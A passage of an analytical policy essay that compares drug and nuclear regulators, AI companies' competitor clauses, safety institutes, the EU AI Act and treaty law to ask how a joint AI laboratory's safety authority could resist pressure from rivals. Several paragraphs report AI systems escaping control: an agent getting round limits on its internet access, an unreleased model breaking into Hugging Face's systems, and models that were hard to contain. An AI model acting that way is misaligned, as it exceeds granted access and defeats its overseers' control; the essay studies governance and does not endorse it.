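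Faster reviews also helped patients by getting useful drugs to them sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that quicker access under the law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper bound for the harm, based on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, is about 56,000 life-years. Even if last-minute approvals were worse, the law as a whole may well have done more good than harm. That comparison depends on being able to withdraw a bad drug before it harms many more people, which would be much harder with an AI model whose weights others had already copied.

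### December approvals

Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6 percent of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

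Drugs approved in these rushes were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The association was stronger in Decembers that followed a slow year, when regulators had more reason to catch up. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more complicated, or that companies timed their applications to benefit from a lax review. However, reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, because a drug that more people take will attract more of them.

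The European Medicines Agency approved its first Covid-19 vaccine four days before Christmas, though a pandemic justifies hurrying. Cohen and colleagues also suggest why regulators in a hurry tend to approve drugs rather than refuse them. People compare regulators around the world by how many drugs they approve, and the number of approvals is visible long before the side effects are. Cohen and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a "holding tank" in which some drugs from busy periods would get another review before final approval. A joint laboratory could do the same for approvals it granted under pressure, as long as it kept the models in-house until that review was finished.

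None of these studies measures the effect of a rival. Congress set the drug deadlines years in advance, for every application, to help patients and companies. A rival program would put pressure on a single decision, perhaps with a few weeks' notice. The drug figures are evidence about what happens when reviewers run short of time, but not about how much review time members would cut for fear of a rival.

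### A new mission for the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a closer match for a safety authority that controls a hazardous technology. Congress created it in 1974 to separate reactor safety from the promotion of nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had been responsible for both when it approved the Fermi reactor.

Fifty years later Congress wanted the NRC to move faster. The House passed the ADVANCE Act by 393 votes to 13 in May 2024 and the Senate by 88 to 2 in June, and President Biden signed it in July. Congress kept adequate protection of public health and safety as the legal test for a licence. But it required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

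The NRC's old mission statement was about protecting the public and the environment and promoting national security. The January 2025 version still begins with protection, but the NRC is now to achieve it by enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology through "efficient and reliable licensing, oversight, and regulation".

The new mission statement could affect a close decision, because a reviewer who wants another test now has to consider whether the delay would unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Defenders of the change can reply that needless delay does harm, and that a regulator with no duty to consider it may demand tests that add nothing to safety.

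### The order of May 2025

President Trump went further on 23 May 2025, when he signed four executive orders on nuclear energy, including Order 14300 on the NRC itself. The NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, lists reforming regulation "while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity" first among the agency's challenges.

The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. The deadline carries a financial penalty, as the drug deadline did, because the order limits how much the NRC can recover from applicants in hourly fees. Trump also gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations.

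The order also reached the standard, the evidence and the outside advisers:

- **Radiation limits.** The NRC assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size, and expects plants to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Trump told it to reconsider both principles. Allowing higher doses would be a lower standard, though the added danger could be small if the NRC's assumption exaggerates the harm from low doses.
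- **Tests by other departments.** If the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested a design and shown that it works safely, the NRC is supposed to examine only the new risks. This avoids repeating work, but the Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026) reports that some of the NRC's own leaders had doubts about its pursuit of efficiency.
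- **Outside advisers.** Trump ordered cuts to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, down to the minimum that the law requires. He could not abolish it by order, because Congress had written the committee into law in 1957.

The NRC continued rewriting its regulations through 2026. The commissioners expected to meet the November deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*. The trade site ISSSource reported that a rule to streamline reactor design licensing had been approved, in a story linked from gHale (2026), *Construction Permit Approved for TX Nuclear Facility*.

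### Rivals abroad or electricity at home

Competition with rival countries was part of the case for faster nuclear approvals. In the opening of Order 14300, Trump argued that nuclear energy could free the United States from dependence on geopolitical rivals, and accused the NRC of ignoring the domestic and geopolitical harm caused by avoiding remote risks. Congress named Russia and China in the ADVANCE Act, but in a section restricting licences for nuclear fuel from companies under their control. That section concerns trade and security and does not speed up the NRC's safety reviews.

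Electricity demand was at least as prominent. The same passage of the order mentions manufacturing and energy-intensive industries such as AI. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said at an NRC briefing that the Act and the order called on the agency to help meet the country's "rapidly growing energy needs". He did not mention China or Russia in that explanation.

On this evidence, the rival was a supporting argument, and demand for electricity would probably have produced much of the same pressure without it. The two are hard to separate completely, because some of the new demand comes from data centres that companies are building to compete in AI. For a joint laboratory, the NRC case is therefore better evidence of how near-unanimous principals can affect a safety authority than of how a rival affects the principals.

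### A dismissed commissioner and a shrinking staff

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. Congress had written the NRC's licensing standard into law, so Trump could not change it alone. But every remaining commissioner now knew they might be dismissed for refusing to go along. In the five-member example, an authority's independence could likewise depend more on who can dismiss its head than on the votes needed to change its rules.

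The dismissal came up again at the 2026 House hearing, along with pressure from the White House and the Department of Energy. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the commissioners whether the NRC's independence was critical to the future of nuclear energy, and all five said it was. Pallone argued that a nuclear revival would be "cut short" if the agency could not guarantee its independence. Vaccine makers had made a similar commercial argument for a strict FDA in 2020. The commissioners' agreement is weaker evidence, because a commissioner who had given in to pressure would have said the same.

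In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Those who left included senior executives and technical experts. Crowell said this openly while the administration was pressing for more reactors, so the dismissal had not silenced every commissioner.

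In June, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), reported that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier. GAO added two more. Among other things, it wanted the NRC to act promptly to have enough knowledgeable staff to review licences for advanced reactors.

The loss of staff matters because Congress paid for more reviewers when it set deadlines for the FDA's drug reviews. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The studies that found no overall harm from faster drug reviews therefore describe a growing agency, and they offer little reassurance about one that has to meet shorter deadlines with fewer experts.

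### The Long Mott permit

On 9 November 2026 the NRC gave Long Mott Energy a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. They are Xe-100 units, small gas-cooled reactors that run at high temperatures (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). No reactor of this type had received an American construction permit in nearly sixty years (Patel, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase*, 2026). The permit was the NRC's third for an advanced reactor that year. The plant will mainly make steam for Dow's factory and send any spare electricity to the grid.

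NRC chairman Ho Nieh used the permit to defend the new deadlines. He said the agency had kept to its 18-month schedule and shown that it could do "rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines", according to the Daily Caller story *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over* (August, 2026). Staff had finished the safety review a month early. An NRC spokeswoman credited a core team of technical experts and close work with the applicant.

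Nieh could be right. A small team that knows the design and raises problems early may do a better job than a large one that passes documents back and forth for years. But meeting the schedule is evidence only of speed, since a careless review would also have finished on time. It would help to know which questions the staff asked, what the company changed in response, and whether anyone wanted more time. Finishing a month early also does not rule out a last-minute rush, since an approval a month before the deadline would have counted as last-minute in the drug study.

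The table puts the five questions to the FDA's deadlines and the NRC's.

| Question | FDA deadlines from 1992 | NRC, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Were the principals unanimous? | Nearly; Congress, companies and patients' groups wanted faster reviews | Nearly, on building reactors; less so on White House control |
| Was a rival the reason? | No | Partly; electricity demand was at least as prominent |
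| What was relaxed? | The review time, and possibly the work on labels | The review time; radiation standards came up for reconsideration |
| What did the law require? | A timely decision, but not an approval | Adequate protection of the public, as before |
| Who broke ranks? | FDA staff, in an anonymous survey | Two senators and 13 representatives, then Crowell over staffing |

The principals may soon be less united. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and August reports that Pallone is widely expected to chair the House committee that oversees the NRC. Pallone is unlikely to oppose new reactors as such. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) heard that Nieh and another new commissioner had won confirmation with support from both parties, and that the House had recently passed six nuclear energy bills by large bipartisan majorities. But a committee chair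 who cares about the NRC's independence can demand documents and call witnesses. The Fermi reactor's critics had relied on a similar division among people who agreed about speed but disagreed about something else.

### Reactors without an operating record

Nobody can yet say whether the faster reviews are less safe. The permit allows Long Mott Energy to build the plant, but running it will require an operating licence from the NRC, and Dow has not decided whether to go ahead with the project. Justice Douglas warned in the Fermi case that money already spent gives an applicant momentum when it seeks an operating licence. Most of the money for this plant has not yet been spent.

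Even several years of safe operation would be weak evidence that a hurried review had not raised the risk of a severe accident. Suppose the risk is one in 10,000 per reactor per year after a careful review and one in 1,000 after a hurried one. Four reactors running for ten years would have a 99.6 percent chance of avoiding a severe accident after the careful review and a 96 percent chance after the hurried one. At the higher risk, they would have to run for about 173 years to reach a 50 percent chance of at least one severe accident.

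Less serious problems, such as design faults that the review missed or unexpected shutdowns, should appear much sooner. The NRC could compare the records of these problems with those from reactors it reviewed more slowly, if it had enough experienced staff.

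## Current practice: AI companies and AI regulators

The American nuclear regulator can refuse a licence even when nearly everyone in Washington wants new reactors. At the leading AI companies, safety reviewers advise management, which makes the decision under policies that the company wrote and can change. Since 2025, the policies of three of these companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have included clauses on what happens if a competitor is less careful. These competitor clauses are the closest current equivalent to a written rule for a laboratory whose rival is gaining.

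### Three competitor clauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework. The company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's leadership decides after an internal Safety Advisory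 Group makes a recommendation.

The clause may not last much longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the April 2025 version to classify the company's new model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a looser clause in a footnote. If a rival had passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation, but not to stay safer than the rival.

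In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the main commitment in that policy, which was to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company also blamed weak regulation. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

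Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved its treatment of rivals from a footnote to an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The appendix remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

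This is the most instructive of the three for a joint laboratory. Anthropic's promise to delay lapses when a rival catches up, whether or not that rival is careless. Belfield's argument for a large lead had the same gap.

Google DeepMind's wording was the vaguest. In version 2.0 of its policy, published in February 2025, the company said that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" (reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). The main text of the current version 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), opens by describing the protocols as the company's current approach, without that condition. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited. Competition could therefore still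 affect a decision without anyone invoking a clause in the policy.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival must have done | Released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | In the 2025 wording, not adopted similar protocols | In 2025, passed a threshold or come close to it; since 2026, caught up |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The company | The company's leaders |
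| What it publishes | An announcement of the adjustment | Nothing specific in the 2025 wording | Regular risk reports |
| Which safeguards remain | More protective ones than the rival's | No stated minimum | At least a match for competitors' efforts |

OpenAI's clause depends on a release that has already happened, which outsiders can often check by testing the model. Anthropic's 2025 footnote also allowed a forecast. Members of a joint laboratory would usually argue from a forecast, and the German bomb and the missile gap show how wrong forecasts can be.

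OpenAI's clause drew criticism from the start, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, OpenAI may rarely need its competitor clause, since management can accept weaker evidence under the ordinary rules without having to announce anything.

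### Marginal risk

The reasoning behind these clauses is that a developer should count only the marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what already exists. If a free model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, a second company's strict safeguards against the same question would inconvenience biology students and stop almost no attackers, who could use the free model.

This works for misuse, where one model can replace another, but much less well for accidents. If a rival's model escapes its developer's control, that does not make a second escape harmless. A safety authority deciding on a training run worries mostly about such accidents, so "the others are doing it too" is a weak reason for it to approve.

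Even for misuse, developers can get the risk calculation wrong when each does it separately. Suppose three careful companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of enabling a catastrophe, and a careless newcomer has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 7.8 percent. Each careful company in turn then relaxes its safeguards and accepts a 2 percent chance.

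| | Chance of at least one catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| Before anyone relaxes | 7.8% |
| After the first company relaxes | 8.8% |
| After the second | 9.7% |
| After the third | 10.6% |

Each company adds less than one percentage point, which it may honestly consider too small to matter, and each is still much safer than the newcomer. Together they add 2.8 points. The newcomer can then point out that going from 5 to 6 percent would also add less than one point.

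OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its standards in one step. But that limit drops if the rival lowers its own standards. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors has the same weakness, because it is only as strict as they are.

There are two ways to stop safety standards from gradually loosening. Developers could measure every relaxation against the standards in place on a fixed date, so that earlier relaxations still count. Or somebody who sees all the developers could add up the risks. A company can do the first alone, but the second needs a regulator or an agreement. A joint laboratory could write a fixed baseline into its founding rules, though its members could vote to change it if they all wanted to.

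### Launches that shortened reviews

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-known case of a rival's release affecting a safety review. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 that an internal presentation proposed a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical, and that the company would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take.

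In March Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public and made its limits fairly plain to users. Two reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard gave inaccurate and dangerous answers. The Times reported that their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation against launching from their document. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis on to a group of senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited experiment. By both accounts, the reviewers' role was advisory and their superiors made the decision to launch.

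OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that the safety team had been pressed to finish testing in about a week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before testing was done. A company spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

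In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's models, who once had months for the work, now sometimes had days. One person who had tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing times. The Decoder noted that the competitor clause appeared shortly after these reports.

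OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The company now improves models frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, and argues that tests have to keep up with this pace while experts continue with "deep dives". This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A machine can run in an hour tests that used to take a team a week, but it only runs tests somebody has already thought of, and those are unlikely to cover a danger that takes two months of probing to find.

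The last case from 2025 is weaker. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken ChatGPT on many tests, OpenAI declared a code red of its own and released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time, but to improve the model rather than to do more safety testing. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in preparation for many months and that the code red was not the reason for the release date.

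The clearest effect of competition in 2026 is the change to Anthropic's commitment to pause. That change, made in February, affects every later model, whereas a shortened review affects only one. To Anthropic's credit, the change was public and dated, like Roosevelt's suspension of the load lines, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the old versions with the changes marked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, could therefore compare the new policy with the earlier commitment. Nobody outside OpenAI can make such a comparison for the weeks that its testers lost.

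These cases also have the same bias as the wartime inquiries, because reporters usually hear about a review only when an employee is upset enough to talk.

### Models held back in 2026

The same companies have also slowed down while competing hard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The framework therefore required safeguards during development, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security requirements.

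Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring added about a fifth to the computing power used by the work it covered. Staff were to pause any activity that set off the highest-level alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

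In September, OpenAI paused again, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says really hurt its competitive position. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车*, 2026), which cites TechCrunch, this pause came after a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got round limits on its internet access and users' images leaked. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a new model by six weeks and said that no incident had prompted the delay. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

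The written rule seems to have mattered in the Astra case. OpenAI defined the Critical level before it had a model that might reach it, then applied the definition to such a model even though the evidence was still uncertain. This was a better outcome than the critics of 2025 would have predicted.

But these events came just after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An embarrassing accident discourages a company from carrying on, much as a penalty for overriding a safety decision does, so it is impossible to tell how firmly OpenAI would have applied the rule without one. Management also decided on the pauses itself, so no one had to overrule it. The pauses are evidence that principals can choose caution in a race, but they do not test what a safety authority could do if the principals had chosen speed.

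*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the disagreements behind these decisions. More than two dozen sources told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees feared executives would put profits first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

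The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. Still, their account suggests that withholding a model from release may not set a company back much in the race. One option under debate was to keep the strongest models for internal use. A company that does this loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

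This problem would be more serious in a joint laboratory. Its member governments do not depend on sales, so if their purpose is to stay ahead of a rival, they could readily accept a ban on releases. A safety authority with power only over releases might go for years without being overridden while the dangerous work continued inside the laboratory. The authority would also need power over training runs and internal use.

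### Calls for a common limit

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and set out principles for legislation, along with a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

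Within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). One of their reasons was that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

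A shared limit would address the weakness of marginal risk, because nobody could use a rival's lower standard as an excuse. But it needs a measure that everyone can check. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. 凤凰网 points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its own internal code. OpenAI's proposal also leaves out how anyone would enforce the standards.

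A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have had little reason to interrupt its own training before a limit applied to everyone. Some versions of such a limit may still suit the leading companies.

### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. Neither institute could block a release, since companies gave them access voluntarily. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and changed the institutes' remits.

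Britain moved first. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower remit still covered most of what a joint laboratory's safety authority would care about. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

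The United States made a bigger change. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre still tests models for dangers to national security. It is also supposed to assess foreign systems, protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, and help keep American standards dominant.

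Here the rival was an explicit part of the reason, and the agency took on a new task as a result. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind American ones in performance, cost and security. This kind of testing could be useful to a safety authority, because its own engineers could test the rival's released models instead of relying on an intelligence estimate of the rival's progress.

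But the same centre also has to promote American AI, as the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote reactors. An agency in that position could be tempted to rate domestic models too favourably or to exaggerate foreign ones, depending on what its minister needed at the time. A joint laboratory that wanted an independent view of a rival would do better to get it from people with no stake in either program.

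### The delay to the EU AI Act

The European case involves a binding law and 27 governments. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Similar rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts were due a year later.

Pressure to postpone the EU's AI rules grew during 2025. In June Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause because the rules were confusing and common technical standards did not exist yet. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year delay. The European Commission answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. In September Mario Draghi, the former central banker whose report on competitiveness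 had become the Commission's economic programme, recommended pausing the high-risk rules until Europe better understood their drawbacks.

At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany asked for a twelve-month delay. The Commission proposed a delay the next day, four months after it had ruled one out.

The competitiveness argument was that European firms already trailed American and Chinese ones and could not afford lawyers and paperwork that their rivals did without. The argument about standards was separate and, to my mind, better, and it would have applied equally if Europe had been ahead. The Act lets a company show that it complies by following technical standards, but the bodies writing them were late, so a firm would have had to meet a legal duty without knowing what would satisfy it.

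The Commission first proposed to start the countdown once the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they were never finished. Governments and the European Parliament preferred certainty, so their May 2026 agreement made those deadlines the fixed dates.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
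| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The text also gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. It added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

The EU relaxed its rules on everyday uses of AI during a debate about global competition, but it did not change the duties on frontier models, which are the closest to a joint laboratory's work. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

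The delay may leave some systems outside the rules even after it ends. The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, so a company that starts selling one in November 2027, before the rules begin, may stay exempt long afterwards. Similarly, if a joint laboratory suspended a rule for three months, training runs begun in that time could remain exempt after the rule returned, unless the suspension required a review of them afterwards.

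Support for a delay was fairly close to unanimous among those with a vote. The largest governments, the Commission and most of the Parliament wanted one, and they differed mainly on its length and form. But consumer and civil rights groups objected publicly, as did some members of the Parliament, and supporters of the delay had to bargain over what went into the text. They did not need unanimity, since a law of this kind requires the approval of the Parliament and of 55 percent of the governments, representing 65 percent of the population.

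Much of it was ordinary lobbying. Companies that would have to pay for compliance asked for relief, and governments that wanted growth agreed with them. But the Commission refused in July, when the request came mostly from industry, and gave way in November, after France and Germany had also asked.

### How far the comparison goes

| Question | Google, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | EU AI Act, 2025 to 2026 |
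|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the principals unanimous? | Senior management, apparently | Apparently | On pausing, apparently | Nearly, on some delay |
| Was a rival the reason? | Yes, ChatGPT | Largely; weak regulation too | No; the danger and an incident led to caution | Partly; late standards too |
| What was relaxed? | The review, by the reviewers' account | The commitment to pause | Nothing; OpenAI added safeguards | The starting date |
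| What did the law require? | No safety approval | No safety approval | OpenAI's own policy required safeguards | A new law to change the dates |
| Who broke ranks? | Two reviewers | Outside critics | Employees worried about later models, anonymously | Civil society groups and some members of the Parliament |

An AI company is in some ways a worse place for a safety authority than a joint laboratory. Its board can change a policy in an afternoon, whereas a treaty amendment usually needs approval from several governments. The company also has no member states that might disagree, and no outside body can stop a training run by refusing approval. Google's reviewers could appeal only to the managers who wanted the launch.

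When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained unusual commitments that its non-profit parent would keep a safety committee with power to halt a release, even where the company's own thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general do not work for OpenAI and gain nothing from a launch, so a committee that wanted to refuse one could expect some support from them, which the advisory group lacks.

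In other respects, companies face more outside pressure to be careful than a joint government laboratory might. An employee who thinks a company has become reckless can resign and join a competitor, or talk to the press. An employee doing classified work in a government laboratory may be able to resign, but talking could be a crime. Companies also have to worry about customers, insurers and courts, while member states can give their laboratory immunity from lawsuits, as CERN's members did. A treaty that removes these outside pressures will have to replace them with something else.

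## Legal texts: what a statute or treaty can hold firm

Governments that set up a joint laboratory could write the safety authority's veto into the laboratory's treaty. Managers could not then change it, but the member governments still could if they all agreed. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets the general rules for amending treaties, and it leaves parties almost free to make any change they all want.

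### What all the members can undo

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 54 they can end it "at any time by consent of all the parties", and Article 57 lets them suspend it in the same way. Their agreement need not be as formal as the original treaty. Some lawyers had argued that only an agreement of equal weight could end a treaty, but the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the Convention was based, treats this as the constitutional practice of particular countries, not as international law.

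Suppose a laboratory's treaty requires a year's notice before any change to the safety rules. Under international law, the members could agree to drop both the notice requirement and the rules without waiting a year, though some might still need their parliaments' approval at home.

The Convention is stricter when only some of the parties want to change a treaty. Under Article 41, they cannot change it among themselves if the treaty prohibits this, or if the change would affect the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. This would stop three of the laboratory's seven members from quietly agreeing on a looser standard for their own training runs, but it would not stop all seven from agreeing to loosen the standard together.

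The members can also change a rule without amending its text. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning. The United Nations Charter, for example, requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members for most decisions. Read literally, this wording would let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining, but the Council has not counted abstentions as vetoes since its early years, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. If a joint laboratory's treaty required an "adequate" review and every member accepted three-week reviews for five years, a three-week review could come to count as adequate under the treaty.

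Neither France nor the United States has joined the Convention, though both accept much of it as customary law. A laboratory with either country as a member should copy the rules it relies on into its own treaty.

### Could a rival count as changed circumstances?

A government that wants to escape a treaty over its partners' objections can invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the modern form of the doctrine behind the 1941 load line suspension. The article is deliberately narrow. It applies only if the change in circumstances is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

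A rival's progress would probably fail at least two of these tests. Governments that set up a laboratory because they were behind the United States and China cannot easily say that they never expected to be behind. And although a rival's gains may give the members more to lose by waiting, their duty to wait for a safety review is the same whether the rival is two years behind or two months ahead.

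The International Court of Justice has been unsympathetic to such claims. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later tried to end the agreement, arguing among other things that communism had collapsed, that the project no longer paid, and that scientists knew more about the environmental damage. The Court rejected this in 1997, saying that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that the treaty already had articles for taking such changes into account. A laboratory's treaty could block claims under Article 62 in the same way, by stating that the members expect a rival to overtake them at some point and have provided for it.

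A government might reply that it foresaw a competitor, but not one whose system could disable its defences within weeks. That argument is better, and a court might consider it. But Article 62 matters only when the members disagree. If they all want faster approvals, they can use Article 57, which requires no reason.

### What an "unamendable" clause adds

Some constitutions contain rules that nobody may amend. Germany's protects human dignity and the federal system this way, and its Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates them. No court has comparable power over states that agree to change their own treaty. The laboratory's members could therefore delete the sentence that makes the safety rule unamendable and then amend the rule, even in the same document.

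The ban on mining in Antarctica shows how such a clause works. The 1991 protocol allows the states with voting rights to change the ban at any time if they all agree, though people often describe it as locked until 2048. The ban has been safe so far because some of those states would refuse.

An unamendable clause would still be worth including. It prohibits side agreements among some of the members, it may influence national courts, and a government that deletes it has to explain why it once promised never to. The clause makes the rules slightly harder to override, but it doesn't increase the number of people who must consent.

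### Devices that raise the price

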